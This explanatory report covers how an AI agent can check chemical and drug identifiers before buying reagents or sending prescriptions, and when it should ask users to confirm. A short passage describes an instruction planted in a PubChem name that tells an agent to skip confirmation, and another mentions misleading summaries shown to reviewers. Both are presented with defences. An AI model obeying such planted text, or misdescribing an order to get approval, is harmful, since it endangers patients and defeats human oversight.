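If the depositors don't agree on an exact structure, PubChem relaxes the comparison in stages. It can ignore isotopes, consider only the main component of a salt, or ignore stereochemistry. This keeps useful names searchable, but one name can be attached to several compounds. "Vitamin B12" was still attached to 22 compounds after filtering.

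Two databases that agree should therefore count as separate evidence only if their data come from different origins. PubChem uses CAS Common Chemistry to check its CAS numbers, so a match between the two should count as one source. A better second check uses a different kind of evidence, such as a systematic name written in the protocol or a molar mass calculated from the amounts it lists.

### Retired codes

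A correct code can go out of date. *CAS Common Chemistry in 2021* (Jacobs, Williams and colleagues, 2022) explains that CAS sometimes discovers that two registered substances are the same, for example because someone first registered one under a trade name without a full structure. CAS Common Chemistry lists the old number on the current number's record. Other databases also delete and replace identifiers. *Reporting Chemical Data in the Environmental Sciences* gives the insecticide DDT as an example of a substance with more than one identifier.

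An old protocol may list a number that has since been retired. An agent that looks it up may find no product, or decide that the protocol and the catalogue refer to different substances. If the issuing organisation names exactly one replacement, the agent can use it and record both numbers. If there is no replacement, or more than one, the agent should hold off on acting.

A drug code may be retired because it duplicated another entry, which is harmless, or because the product left the market. In the second case, the nearest active code may belong to a product with a different strength or release form, so the doctor has to choose the replacement. The agent should check a code's status each time it places an order, because a repeat prescription may carry a code that has since been retired.

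### Stale caches and outages

MoleculeResolver stores earlier search results in a local cache so that it doesn't have to repeat searches. By default, these entries never expire, so if PubChem corrects a wrong structure, the program can keep returning the old one indefinitely. Its batch searches also save failed lookups by default, so a compound that a database adds later may still seem to be missing.

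An agent should give each cache entry an expiry date and clear its stored RxNorm results when a new RxNorm release comes out. Before a purchase or prescription, it should repeat the lookup and compare the result with the stored record. If the two differ, the agent should pause, because either one may be wrong.

An outage can change an answer without causing an error message. MoleculeResolver's function for searching many names at once ignores errors by default, so a service that fails is left out of the comparison. If the minimum is set to one service, a result from any remaining service is enough. The same request could then return dimethyl fumarate on Monday and dimethylformamide on Tuesday because one database was offline.

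The resolver should report "no match" and "no response" as different results. The designer can list the sources that must respond before the agent may act, and keep a local copy of those that offer downloads. If a required source is down and there is no recent copy, the agent should wait rather than rely on the model's memory.

A source can also shut down permanently, as ChemIDplus, a US government database of chemicals, did in 2022. Williams and Richard stress how much public databases depend on government funding. Dated local copies also protect against such closures.

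### A compromised lookup service

An attacker who controls a lookup service, or the connection to it, could return a real code for the wrong substance. The code would exist in the registry and pass any check-digit test. If the attacker also changed the name on the record to match the user's request, comparing the two would not reveal the error.

Ordinary security measures prevent much of this. The resolver should connect only to a fixed list of addresses that the model can't change, over encrypted connections that verify the server's identity. It should also check that any software or data file it downloads is the one the publisher released. The MoleculeResolver download page, for example, lists a hash for each file and a signed record of how the publisher built it. An installer can recompute the hash and reject a file that doesn't match. Checking files this way protects the program, but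 not the answers it later receives from PubChem or any other service.

The resolver can also look up a few well-known substances every day and raise an alarm if an answer changes. This would catch a broken or crudely altered service, but probably not an attacker who changed a single record. For a substance that could seriously hurt someone, the agent should check a second source run by a different organisation, as well as asking the user to confirm.

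Kim and colleagues observe that PubChem's depositors can submit virtually anything as a name, and the most common entries before filtering included "NULL", "N/A" and apparent error messages. An attacker might therefore be able to plant an instruction without breaking in, by depositing a name that tells an AI agent to skip confirmation. A language model that reads the record might follow it. A program should pass the model only the fields it needs and reject names that are implausibly long or read like instructions. The ordering tool should require confirmation whatever the model writes.

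### What counts as a trusted source

A source can be reliable for one fact and unreliable for another. CAS assigns CAS numbers, so its own records settle which substance a number belongs to. Jacobs and colleagues warn that free websites typically don't get their CAS numbers directly from CAS. But CAS doesn't know what a supplier put in a bottle. The agent should trace each fact to the organisation that assigns it or has direct knowledge of it:

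| What the agent needs to know | Purchase of a reagent | US prescription |
|---|---|---|
| Which substance or drug a code means | CAS's own records | The current RxNorm release |
| What the product contains | The supplier's current product page, then the certificate for the lot | The current FDA-approved label |
| Whether the record fits the request | The name and amounts in the protocol | The drug, strength, form and purpose in the request |
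| Sources for suggestions only | PubChem and other collections of deposited data | Approximate searches and general chemical databases |

CAS Common Chemistry is a good first choice for a purchase, but it covers only about 500,000 substances, a small fraction of the CAS registry. Its licence permits only non-commercial use, so a company's agent would need a paid service or separate permission. Its computer-readable structures can also contain errors, because CAS converts them from its own format. Glüge and colleagues found a related fault in SciFinder, where the SMILES for a salt with two sodium ions shows only one. An agent can therefore trust CAS for the registry number but should confirm the molar mass with the supplier before a robot weighs out the chemical.

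When CAS Common Chemistry doesn't list a substance and the agent can't use SciFinder, the agent can still order it if the supplier's page agrees with independent evidence, such as a systematic name in the protocol. Agreement between two websites isn't enough if they may have copied the same record.

For a prescription, the RxNorm code must be active and specific enough to order from. Outside the US, the agent should use the national drug vocabulary and the label approved in that country. A hospital's own drug list shows what the pharmacy stocks, but someone at the hospital matched each entry to a standard code, and those matches can be wrong, as Ahn and colleagues found in Texas. A pharmacist should check each drug's code against RxNorm before an agent uses the list, and again whenever the hospital changes the entry.

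## Reading the identity back to the user

A lookup can work correctly and still return the wrong drug if a speech recogniser turns a doctor's "hydroxyzine" into "hydralazine" or a user confuses two names. If nothing in the request points to the mistake, the agent can catch it only by reading the drug's identity back to the user.

### What to put in the message

Showing the doctor only a code doesn't help. RxCUI 995258 means a 25 mg hydroxyzine tablet, but hardly anyone knows that, and nobody could work it out from the digits. Nobody can read a molecule from an InChIKey either. Chemists may recognise some CAS numbers, but probably only those of a few common solvents.

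These two messages are too short to be much use:

- "Confirm hydralazine 25 mg tablet?"
- "Order CAS 10294-33-4, 100 mL?"

A doctor who expects to see hydroxyzine can easily misread the first. The second gives a number that suppliers use for both pure boron tribromide and its solution in dichloromethane. A better message has five parts:

| Part | Drug | Reagent |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own words | You dictated: "hydralazine 25 mg, one tablet at night" | Your protocol: "BBr3 (1.0 M in DCM, 12 mL, 12 mmol)" |
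| Resolved name | Hydralazine 25 mg oral tablet | Boron tribromide, 1.0 M solution in dichloromethane |
| Difference from the nearest look-alike | Lowers blood pressure. Hydroxyzine, a similar name, treats itching. | This is the solution. The pure liquid is about ten times as concentrated. |
| Amount | 30 tablets | One 100 mL bottle |
| Action | Send this prescription to the pharmacy? | Buy this for the laboratory? |

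The most useful difference to read back to the user depends on which two substances could be confused. For two drugs with similar names, it is usually what they treat. For metoprolol tartrate and metoprolol succinate, it is how fast the tablet releases the drug, and for forms of copper sulfate, it is how much water the crystals contain. Fumaric and maleic acid need a drawing or a plain description of the structure.

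A program should fill in the message from the stored record used for the order. If the language model writes the message freely, it could describe hydroxyzine while the order contains hydralazine. An attacker could also use a harmless-looking summary to get a reviewer's approval, a risk that Google DeepMind anticipates in work cited by *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The description of what a drug treats should likewise come from its approved label, not from the model's memory.

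The agent must also keep the order on hold until the doctor replies. *Tool: Check-Back (or Repeat-Back)*, a guide from the US health agency AHRQ, warns that people may not read emails and texts promptly.

### Read-back over the telephone

In hospitals, the person who receives a spoken message repeats it, and the sender confirms or corrects it. Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues trace the idea to aviation, where pilots have to repeat instructions they receive (*Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, 2004).

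The Royal College of Pathologists describes a call about an urgent kidney biopsy. A busy trainee wrote down no evidence of rejection, when the finding was worrying but did not meet the formal criteria. The pathologist asked the trainee to read the note back and corrected it.

The South African study *An audit on the reporting of critical results in a tertiary institute* (Rensburg, 2009) monitored a month of calls in which laboratory doctors reported critical results. Recipients had to repeat the patient's name, folder number and results. The 472 calls contained 51 errors, a rate of 10.8%.

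About 65% of the errors involved the folder number, and 6% involved the patient's name. Some recipients left the number out rather than getting it wrong, but the difference is still a reason not to rely on people to handle codes. The audit had no comparison group, and it couldn't count errors that both people on the call missed.

Repeating something also helps the person who repeats it. Boyd, Cumin and colleagues (2014), in *Read-back improves information transfer in simulated clinical crises*, studied videos of simulated emergencies. Compared with anaesthetists who said nothing, those who read an item of information back were 8.27 times more likely to know it, and those who replied without repeating it were 3.16 times more likely. The anaesthetists chose how to respond, so part of the gap may reflect who was paying attention.

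When an agent reads an order back, the user only has to look at a screen. The user can still correct a mishearing, as the pathologist did, but doesn't get the benefit of saying the name. This is one reason to ask the user for more than a click in risky cases.

### Capital letters and reasons for treatment

Mixed-case lettering, as in hydrALAzine and hydrOXYzine, is the easiest way to make two names look different. According to *A systematic literature review on strategies to avoid look-alike errors of labels*, participants made fewer errors with it in six of seven experiments. The only study in a hospital found no benefit, though it had methodological limitations. An agent can use the lettering in its message but shouldn't rely on it.

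Dutch pharmacies tried combining mixed-case lettering with a direct question. When staff entered certain drugs for the first time for a patient, they saw a pop-up with a question such as "DexamethaSONe or dexamphetAMINe?", which they could dismiss with one click. *Preventing dispensing errors by alerting for drug confusions* surveyed staff who had noticed these alerts. About 75% said they had checked the drug, 15% said they had ignored the alert because they knew they had the right one, and 9% said an alert had prevented a mix-up in their pharmacy. These figures are self-reported, so the true effect could be smaller or larger. The pop-up left out the most helpful fact, that one drug is a steroid and the other a stimulant.

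The best evidence for showing users what a drug treats comes from a hospital and its clinics in Chicago. In *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors*, Galanter, Bryson and colleagues (2014) analysed alerts that appeared when a doctor ordered certain drugs and the patient's record listed no matching condition. Each alert showed one or more conditions the drug treats, and the doctor could add one to the record, ignore the alert or cancel the order.

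Galanter and colleagues counted an intercepted error only if it met all of these conditions:

1. The prescriber didn't complete the first order.
2. Within five minutes, the same prescriber ordered a drug with a similar name for the same patient.
3. Two clinicians checked the patient's chart, and neither found a plausible reason for the first drug.

In one study, prescribers saw 127,458 alerts, which intercepted 176 errors, or about one for every 724 alerts. The study had no control group, and nobody knows how many errors got past the alerts.

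In 100 of the 176 errors, the prescriber had started to order fluticasone but wanted fluticasone nasal. The ingredient's name alone wouldn't have revealed these errors, because only the form was wrong. Excluding that pair, the alerts caught about 0.6 errors per 1,000. They caught hydralazine in place of hydroxyzine twice.

The 176 errors involved 39 pairs of names, and 36 of them weren't on the most widely used list of confused drug names. An agent therefore can't rely on such a list alone to find the nearest look-alike. It should also search the whole drug list for names with similar spelling or sound, and for other forms of the same ingredient.

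### Clicking, retyping and pausing

A large trial compared two ways of confirming an order, though it concerned the identity of the patient, not the drug. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, randomly assigned 4,028 healthcare providers to three groups:

| Group | What happened before an order | Odds of a wrong-patient event, compared with no alert |
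|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 1.00 |
| Click to confirm | The screen showed the patient's name, sex and age, and the provider clicked once | 0.84 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.98) |
| Re-entry | The provider typed the patient's initials, sex and age | 0.60 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.71) |

The providers opened 901,776 ordering sessions. The researchers looked for orders that someone cancelled and soon placed again for a different patient. In an earlier check, 170 of 223 such events (76%) were real wrong-patient orders. This method misses errors the provider never noticed.

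Typing the patient's details reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 40%, and clicking to confirm them reduced the odds by 16%. Columbia University's *Our Impact* gives a rate of 58 wrong-patient orders per 100,000 from the earlier phase of the research. At that rate, clicking would prevent about 9 errors per 100,000 orders and typing about 23. Typing added 6.6 seconds each time.

Even short pauses add up. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a study in five New York emergency departments, where doctors had to wait 2.5 seconds and then confirm the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, but avoiding each error took 1.5 hours of doctors' time.

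Some changes help without requiring the user to do anything. A newborn unit replaced temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson" with ones that include the mother's first name, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson". Columbia University reports that the odds of a near-miss wrong-patient order fell by 36%. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers more than 2.5 million orders and links photographs to fewer wrong-patient errors. In *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) found 40% lower odds of these events at a children's hospital system when the record had a photo. None of these three studies was a randomised trial.

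These results may not carry over to drugs. A doctor usually knows which patient they are treating, so retyping the initials draws on something they know independently of the screen, but a doctor who has confused two drug names will retype the wrong one. The results with photographs and newborns' names still support showing a distinguishing feature, as the five-part message does.

### A name on the screen that nobody acted on

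In December 2017, a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center needed a sedative before a scan. The doctor ordered Versed, a brand of midazolam, and a pharmacist verified the order. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* describes what happened next, based on a federal investigation.

A nurse looking for Versed typed "VE" into a computerised medicine cabinet. The cabinet searched generic names by default, so it didn't find the drug. The nurse used an override that gave access to more drugs, typed "VE" again and selected the first result. This was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

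The nurse had more chances to notice the error when handling the vial. Vecuronium comes as a powder, whereas Versed comes as a liquid. The nurse turned the vial over to read the mixing instructions but didn't read the name on the front. The vial also carried a warning that the drug was a paralysing agent. The nurse wrote "Versed" on the bag, gave the injection and left. The patient stopped breathing and later died. The error was discovered when another nurse received the bag with the empty vial.

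Accounts of the screen differ. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices describes a red-box warning that the drug should have an urgent order, which didn't address whether it was the right drug. NPR's *As a nurse faces prison for a deadly error, her colleagues worry* reports that, according to court documents, the nurse passed at least five warnings or pop-ups about the drug's paralysing effect.

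Bypassing warnings may have become routine. According to NPR, the nurse testified that this patient's care alone had needed at least 20 overrides in three days. A former colleague also testified that nurses could use overrides to get around delays at the cabinets, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death*. The hospital has neither confirmed nor denied that overrides were widespread.

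The case shows that displaying a drug's name does little when someone already believes they have the right drug and has learned to click through warnings. A longer warning might well have been ignored too. But the hospital's records contained a verified order for midazolam, which a program could have compared with the vecuronium the nurse selected. An agent's software should make such comparisons itself and limit its questions to things only the user knows.

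The Institute for Safe Medication Practices recommends that, before releasing a paralysing drug, cabinets require the user to give a purpose, with no "other" option, and to verify that the patient is or will be on a ventilator. "To relax her for a scan" wouldn't fit vecuronium, so the question could expose the mistake even if the nurse misread the name. The organisation also recommends searching brand and generic names together. An agent should likewise show both names if the user asked for a brand.

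According to KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted in Patient's Death*, the two largest makers of drug cabinets have since updated their machines, and one update requires users to type more than two letters before the cabinet lists any drugs. A jury convicted the nurse of negligent homicide in 2022, although state health officials had concluded that the hospital also bore heavy responsibility. An organisation that relies on read-back should not make the same mistake of treating a click as proof that the user checked.

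### How people approve an agent's actions

Recent studies of AI agents show similar habits. People stop paying attention after many prompts, a problem researchers call approval fatigue. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test. It reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so that rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

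Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and a doctor may take more care over a patient. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is a strong reason not to ask for routine confirmation all day.

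An automated check can't fully replace read-back, because it can't detect when a speech recogniser has misheard the doctor. The user's attention is therefore worth saving for such errors.

People do sometimes reject what an agent proposes. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software jobs to supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task. Among the 34 people who had to approve every action, these were some of the results:

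| Action outside the task | Approved by |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

Overall, they approved 40.3% of the actions outside the task, but only 32% for the six actions other than the phone call. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount of money. People may well have judged the call harmless and weighed the other actions more carefully. A wrong drug name is harder to judge, because sending a prescription is exactly what the user requested.

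Yan also tested a design in which a model reviewed each action first and passed only ten to the user. Those users still approved 46.1% of the actions outside the task. Fewer prompts didn't make people stricter in this short test, though they may reduce fatigue over a working day.

More information doesn't guarantee better checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's work, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Participants who tended to find the defects were about as confident as those who didn't. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

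The five-part message could have the same weakness, since it looks thorough and may reassure a doctor who barely reads it. A designer should therefore put the deciding fact, such as "lowers blood pressure", where the user will see it first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human oversight works only if people can see what the agent is doing without relying on the agent. A link to the drug's label or the supplier's page lets the user check the agent's description.

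### Asking for an answer instead of a click

If users approve without reading, a designer can require an answer that depends on the drug. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. The gap suggests that people don't approve everything by reflex, but it doesn't prove that they read plans more closely, because plans probably need changes more often than single commands.

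There are several ways to ask. The table gives what each would probably catch. The trials above didn't compare them for drug names.

| What the user does | The software has the wrong drug, but the user knows the right name | The user has the wrong name in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks "confirm" | Catches it if the user reads the name closely | Catches it if the user reads what the drug treats |
| Types the first five letters of the name | Catches it if those letters differ | Misses it, because the user types the same wrong name |
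| Chooses between two described drugs | Catches it if the user reads both options | Catches it if the user reads what each drug treats |
| States the purpose | Catches it if the drugs treat different conditions | Catches it if the drugs treat different conditions |

Choosing between candidates is quick, and a user can't do it by always clicking the same button if the program varies the order and preselects nothing. The doctor might see "hydralazine, for high blood pressure", "hydroxyzine, for itching" and "neither", which is needed because the right drug may not be on the list.

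But users can also pick the wrong drug from a list, as the doctor who ordered procarbazine instead of prochlorperazine did. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 orders and has the wrong drug in 10 of them. A forced choice lets users correct 6 of those. If they also click the wrong option in 1 of every 2,000 correct orders, they add about 5 new errors, so the total falls only from 10 to 9.

Software can recover most of that loss by comparing the user's choice with the original request and asking again when they differ, since few users will slip twice in a row. In this example, the 6 corrections and the 5 slips all differ from what the agent first resolved, so the program would ask again in those 11 cases. It could ask, "You dictated hydralazine but chose hydroxyzine. Which do you want?"

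Asking what the drug or chemical is for makes the user supply a fact that isn't on the screen instead of picking from a list. But it takes longer, and the answer doesn't always help. Both forms of metoprolol treat high blood pressure, so the agent has to ask whether the doctor wants the slow-release tablet or the ordinary one. For boron tribromide, the chemist can choose between "1.0 M solution" and "pure liquid", and a program can check the choice against the volume and moles in the protocol.

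## Deciding which mentions to look up and when to interrupt

A designer has to decide which mentions the agent looks up silently and, separately, which results it stops to ask the user about. A lookup takes a few seconds of computer time, but a question takes the user's attention, and in Anthropic's test of its coding agent, users' attention ran short after about 50 prompts. If every lookup led to a question, the agent would either interrupt the user about routine substances such as ethanol or skip lookups to avoid interrupting.

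### Three policies for lookup

Suppose a chemist gives an agent a paper that mentions 150 substances and asks it to order the reagents for one reaction that uses six of them.

| Policy | What the agent looks up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | All 150 mentions | Most of the work serves no purpose |
| Only before an action | The six names the model has written into the order | The model may have misread a name earlier |
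| By risk | Any names that seem dangerous | The agent must know the substance to know its risk |

Looking up all 150 mentions wastes requests but does no other harm. Waiting for the order takes fewer requests, but the lookup may come too late. If the model has already expanded "DMF" to the wrong name, the lookup will find a valid record for the wrong substance.

A better policy is for the agent to look up every mention of a substance that it orders or relies on when deciding what to order, starting from the word in the original text. For a prescription, this includes the patient's current medicines, because misreading one of their names could hide a dangerous interaction.

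### Why risk is a poor guide to what to look up

Sorting names by risk could leave a dangerous drug unchecked, because the agent would have to sort the names before looking them up and could put a misread name in the safe group. The approach does seem efficient, since the agent would look up opioids and blood thinners but skip antacids.

The Chicago alerts that Galanter and colleagues analysed include such pairs. Five times, a prescriber began an order for propranolol, a heart drug, but wanted propofol, an anaesthetic that can stop a patient's breathing. In two other cases, the prescriber began with hydralazine and ended up ordering hydromorphone, a strong opioid. An agent could make a similar error if a doctor asked for hydralazine and the model wrote "hydromorphone" into the order. If the agent decided whether to do a lookup based on the name the doctor gave, it would skip the lookup and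 the opioid would go through unchecked.

Spelling doesn't reliably show which names need care either. In 10 of the 39 confused pairs, the two names shared neither their first three letters nor their last three. One such pair was metoprolol, a heart drug, and ketorolac, a painkiller.

Risk becomes more useful after the lookup, when a program can determine it from the identifier in the order and use it to help decide whether to interrupt the user.

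### Sorting by action and reversibility

A program always knows which tool the agent is about to use, even if the agent has misread the substance. It can therefore sort actions by how easily someone could undo them:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | What the agent does after the lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a paper | Yes, by correcting the text | Shows the name it found |
| Buy a common reagent | Usually, by cancelling or returning it | Lists every identity and asks for one approval of the whole order |
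| Send a prescription | Until the patient takes the drug | Shows the identity, and asks a separate question if the risk justifies it |
| Start an injection or mix reactive chemicals | No | Asks a separate question unless an independent check has settled the identity |

The one approval in the second row is the confirmation the ordering tool already requires. The separate questions are in addition to this confirmation and should be rare.

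Showing an identity without asking about it is a useful compromise between interrupting and saying nothing. For example, the patient photographs in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* appeared at the top of the record and took no extra time from staff.

A designer can also make an action easier to undo by delaying it. In *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians at a large health system placed 5,462,029 medication orders in 2018 and withdrew 259,171 of them (4.7%) within 30 minutes. Not all of these were mistakes, but an earlier study they cite found that 66% of medication orders cancelled within 45 minutes were errors.

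An agent could hold a non-urgent order for half an hour before sending it, while showing the user which substance it identified. The user would have time to cancel, and the agent wouldn't have to interrupt with a question. The delay may help less than it did in the hospital data, because someone who delegates an order to an agent may not look at it again.

### What lookups cost

The public services are free but limit how many requests a program can send. These limits come from the National Library of Medicine's *Terms of Service*, PubChem's *Programmatic Access* and openFDA's *Authentication*, which covers the FDA's public data service:

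| Service | Request limit | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| RxNorm | 20 a second, or 100 with a free key | The library recommends storing results for 12 to 24 hours |
| PubChem | 5 a second | Each request can take at most 30 seconds |
| openFDA | 240 a minute and 120,000 a day with a free key | 1,000 a day without a key |

The health system that Spector and colleagues studied has 5.46 million medication orders a year, or about 15,000 a day. If each order needed five requests, the average would be just under one request a second. A peak ten times as high would still fit within RxNorm's basic limit. The daily total would also fit within openFDA's daily limit, but the peak would be about 520 requests a minute, more than twice what openFDA allows.

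A busy agent can reduce its requests by storing results. RxNorm's service changes only after each full monthly release, according to the National Library of Medicine's *APIs*, so a result stored earlier the same day is nearly always current. A hospital can also install the service on its own computers, which removes the limit on requests.

Exceeding a request limit can look like a failed search. RxNorm's service returns an error until the program slows down, and PubChem may send an ordinary web page instead of data when overloaded. The resolver should record both as "no response", wait, and try again.

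Lookup also takes little time. It added about 3.4 seconds per term in Ahn and colleagues' test, and an agent can run several lookups at once.

Licence fees depend on the source. RxCUIs are in the public domain under the National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm Terms of Service*, but the full dataset requires a free licence to download and includes some content that belongs to private companies. A CAS customer's own licence takes precedence over the general rules in CAS's *Information Use Policy* (2024). A company should check that its licence allows automated use before connecting an agent.

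Interrupting people is a much larger burden. In *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, retyping a patient's details added 6.2 seconds to each ordering session at first, and 4.0 seconds for staff who were used to it. At 4 seconds for each of 5.46 million orders, confirmation would take about 6,000 hours a year. Some of that time would be wasted, because the patient's details remained visible behind the pop-up and staff could copy them without checking who the patient was.

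False holds are another problem. A chemist who has to explain that "EtOH" means ethanol loses a minute, and an order that arrives while the chemist is away may wait until the next day. The laboratory can count these holds to find which abbreviations to add to its list.

### A rule for interrupting

Four quantities determine whether a question is worth asking:

- *p* is the chance that the identity is still wrong after the lookup and all automatic checks.
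- *d* is the chance that the user notices the error and corrects it.
- *L* is the loss if the error goes through.
- *c* is the cost of asking, in the same units as *L*.

If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, it always pays *c*, and an error still gets through when the user fails to notice it, so the expected loss is:

*c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*

Asking is better when this is smaller than *pL*. Subtracting *p*(1 − *d*)*L* from both sides leaves a simple rule. Ask when:

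*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The next table applies it to a bottle of acetone and a high-risk injection, using invented values of *p*, *L* and *c*. A cost of $1 is about 30 seconds of someone's time at $120 an hour. The injection's loss is based on the assumptions that one wrong injection in 200 is fatal and that a death is valued at $10 million. The value of *d* is 17%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked early in a session.

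| | Acetone | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| *d* | 17% | 17% |
| *L* | $60 for a replacement and a short delay | $50,000 |
| *p* × *d* × *L* | $0.005 | $4.25 |
| *c* | $1 | $1 |
| Ask? | No | Yes |

The question about acetone is worth half a cent and costs a dollar. The agent should just list acetone in the order.

The same rule explains why an agent should stop and ask when a name is ambiguous. If a solvent's abbreviation has two equally likely meanings, *p* is 50%. A user choosing between two named solvents will probably pick the right one, so *d* might be 90%. Asking is worth $27 even if the mistake would cost only $60.

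*L* depends on both the substance the user wanted and the one in the order. A patient who gets a vitamin instead of a blood thinner may have a stroke, even though the vitamin itself does no harm. A program that calculates *L* from only the drug in the order would set it too low in this case.

As with a forced choice, some users will change a correct answer to a wrong one. If that happens in a share *q* of correct orders, the benefit falls by about *q* × *L*. If *p* is 1 in 2,000 and *d* is 17%, the question does more harm than good once users make more than about one correct order in 12,000 wrong, unless software asks again when an answer conflicts with the request.

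The least reliable number is *p*. Galanter and colleagues cite studies that found at least one wrong-drug error per 1,000 prescriptions, but the highest estimate in *The problem of look-alike, sound-alike name errors* is about one name mix-up in 45,000. The first figure covers more kinds of error, which may explain part of the gap. In the injection example, the question is worth $8.50 using the first figure and 19 cents using the second, which reverses the decision, so an organisation needs to measure *p* for its own agent.

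An ordering agent should also let *p* vary between orders. Chen and colleagues had annotators review only the 35% of ChemEAGLE's output with lower confidence scores, and the result was 96.6% accurate. The agent could set *p* higher for dictated requests, rare names and drugs that don't fit the stated purpose.

### How questions weaken one another

The rule treats each question separately, but *d* falls as the number of questions grows. The best evidence comes from hospital and clinic software that alerts doctors to problems such as drug interactions and allergies.

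Doctors dismiss most of these alerts. At two Saudi hospitals, they overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. On the inpatient wards, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports a lower override rate, 64%, in one emergency department.

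Overriding an alert can be reasonable. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers judged only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. They had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share among all alerts may be higher. Still, someone who sees a dozen irrelevant alerts for each relevant one has good reason to expect the next to be irrelevant.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested what makes clinicians stop responding to alerts. They studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York City. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 care reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year, and accepted roughly a fifth of the reminders but less than 1% of the drug alerts.

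Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats for the same patient. But seeing more patients made no difference, and acceptance of six new reminders didn't steadily decline after their launch. This suggests that the number of reminders per visit matters more than how long clinicians have been seeing them.

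The study was observational, and clinicians who got more reminders may have had more complicated patients. Evidence from other studies is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential review that found no link between the number of alerts and the share overridden, but *Public health communications and alert fatigue* found that each extra message a week cut health workers' odds of recalling a message's content by 41%.

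Suppose *d* starts at 17% and falls by 30% with each additional question in a visit. This only illustrates how such a decline would affect the injection question, because accepting a reminder isn't the same as noticing a wrong drug.

| Questions in the visit | *d* | Value of the injection question | Worth its $1 cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0% | $4.25 | Yes |
| 2 | 11.9% | $2.98 | Yes |
| 3 | 8.3% | $2.08 | Yes |
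| 4 | 5.8% | $1.46 | Yes |
| 5 | 4.1% | $1.02 | Barely |
| 6 | 2.9% | $0.71 | No |

Asking five routine questions is enough to make the injection question not worth asking. One routine question costs a dollar to answer and also lowers the value of the injection question by about $1.30. A designer should add that second amount to *c*.

In the last row, following the rule literally would mean the agent stops asking about the injection. The sensible response is to remove the other five questions instead. If that isn't possible, the agent should send the order to be checked by a pharmacist who hasn't seen the earlier prompts.

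Repeated questions are the easiest to remove. Nearly a third of the drug alerts in Ancker and colleagues' study were repeats for the same patient within a year. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* suggests letting clinicians "snooze" an alert for a year. An agent could record a doctor's confirmation of a patient's hydroxyzine tablets and ask again only if the drug, strength, form or purpose changes.

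Sorting alerts by urgency is another common proposal, but *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* found evidence only from single-site studies, which showed that it was feasible. A designer who adopts it should measure whether users catch more errors as a result.

### High-alert drug lists

Official lists of dangerous drugs can help a program set *L*. The best known is ISMP's *High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024), which covers drugs that are especially likely to cause serious harm when someone uses them in error. ISMP notes that mistakes with these drugs may be no more common than with others, so a program can't use the list to estimate *p*.

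The list can lag behind known dangers. The main addition in 2024 was tranexamic acid injection, which controls bleeding. ISMP had already warned repeatedly that staff were confusing the drug's vials with those of anaesthetics. Mistaken injection near the spinal cord kills about half of patients.

At $10 million per death, *L* is about $5 million. Even if *p* is only 1 in 45,000 and a tired user notices only 5% of errors, asking before a spinal injection is worth more than $5. So the agent should ask before the most dangerous actions, even if nobody knows *p* very well.

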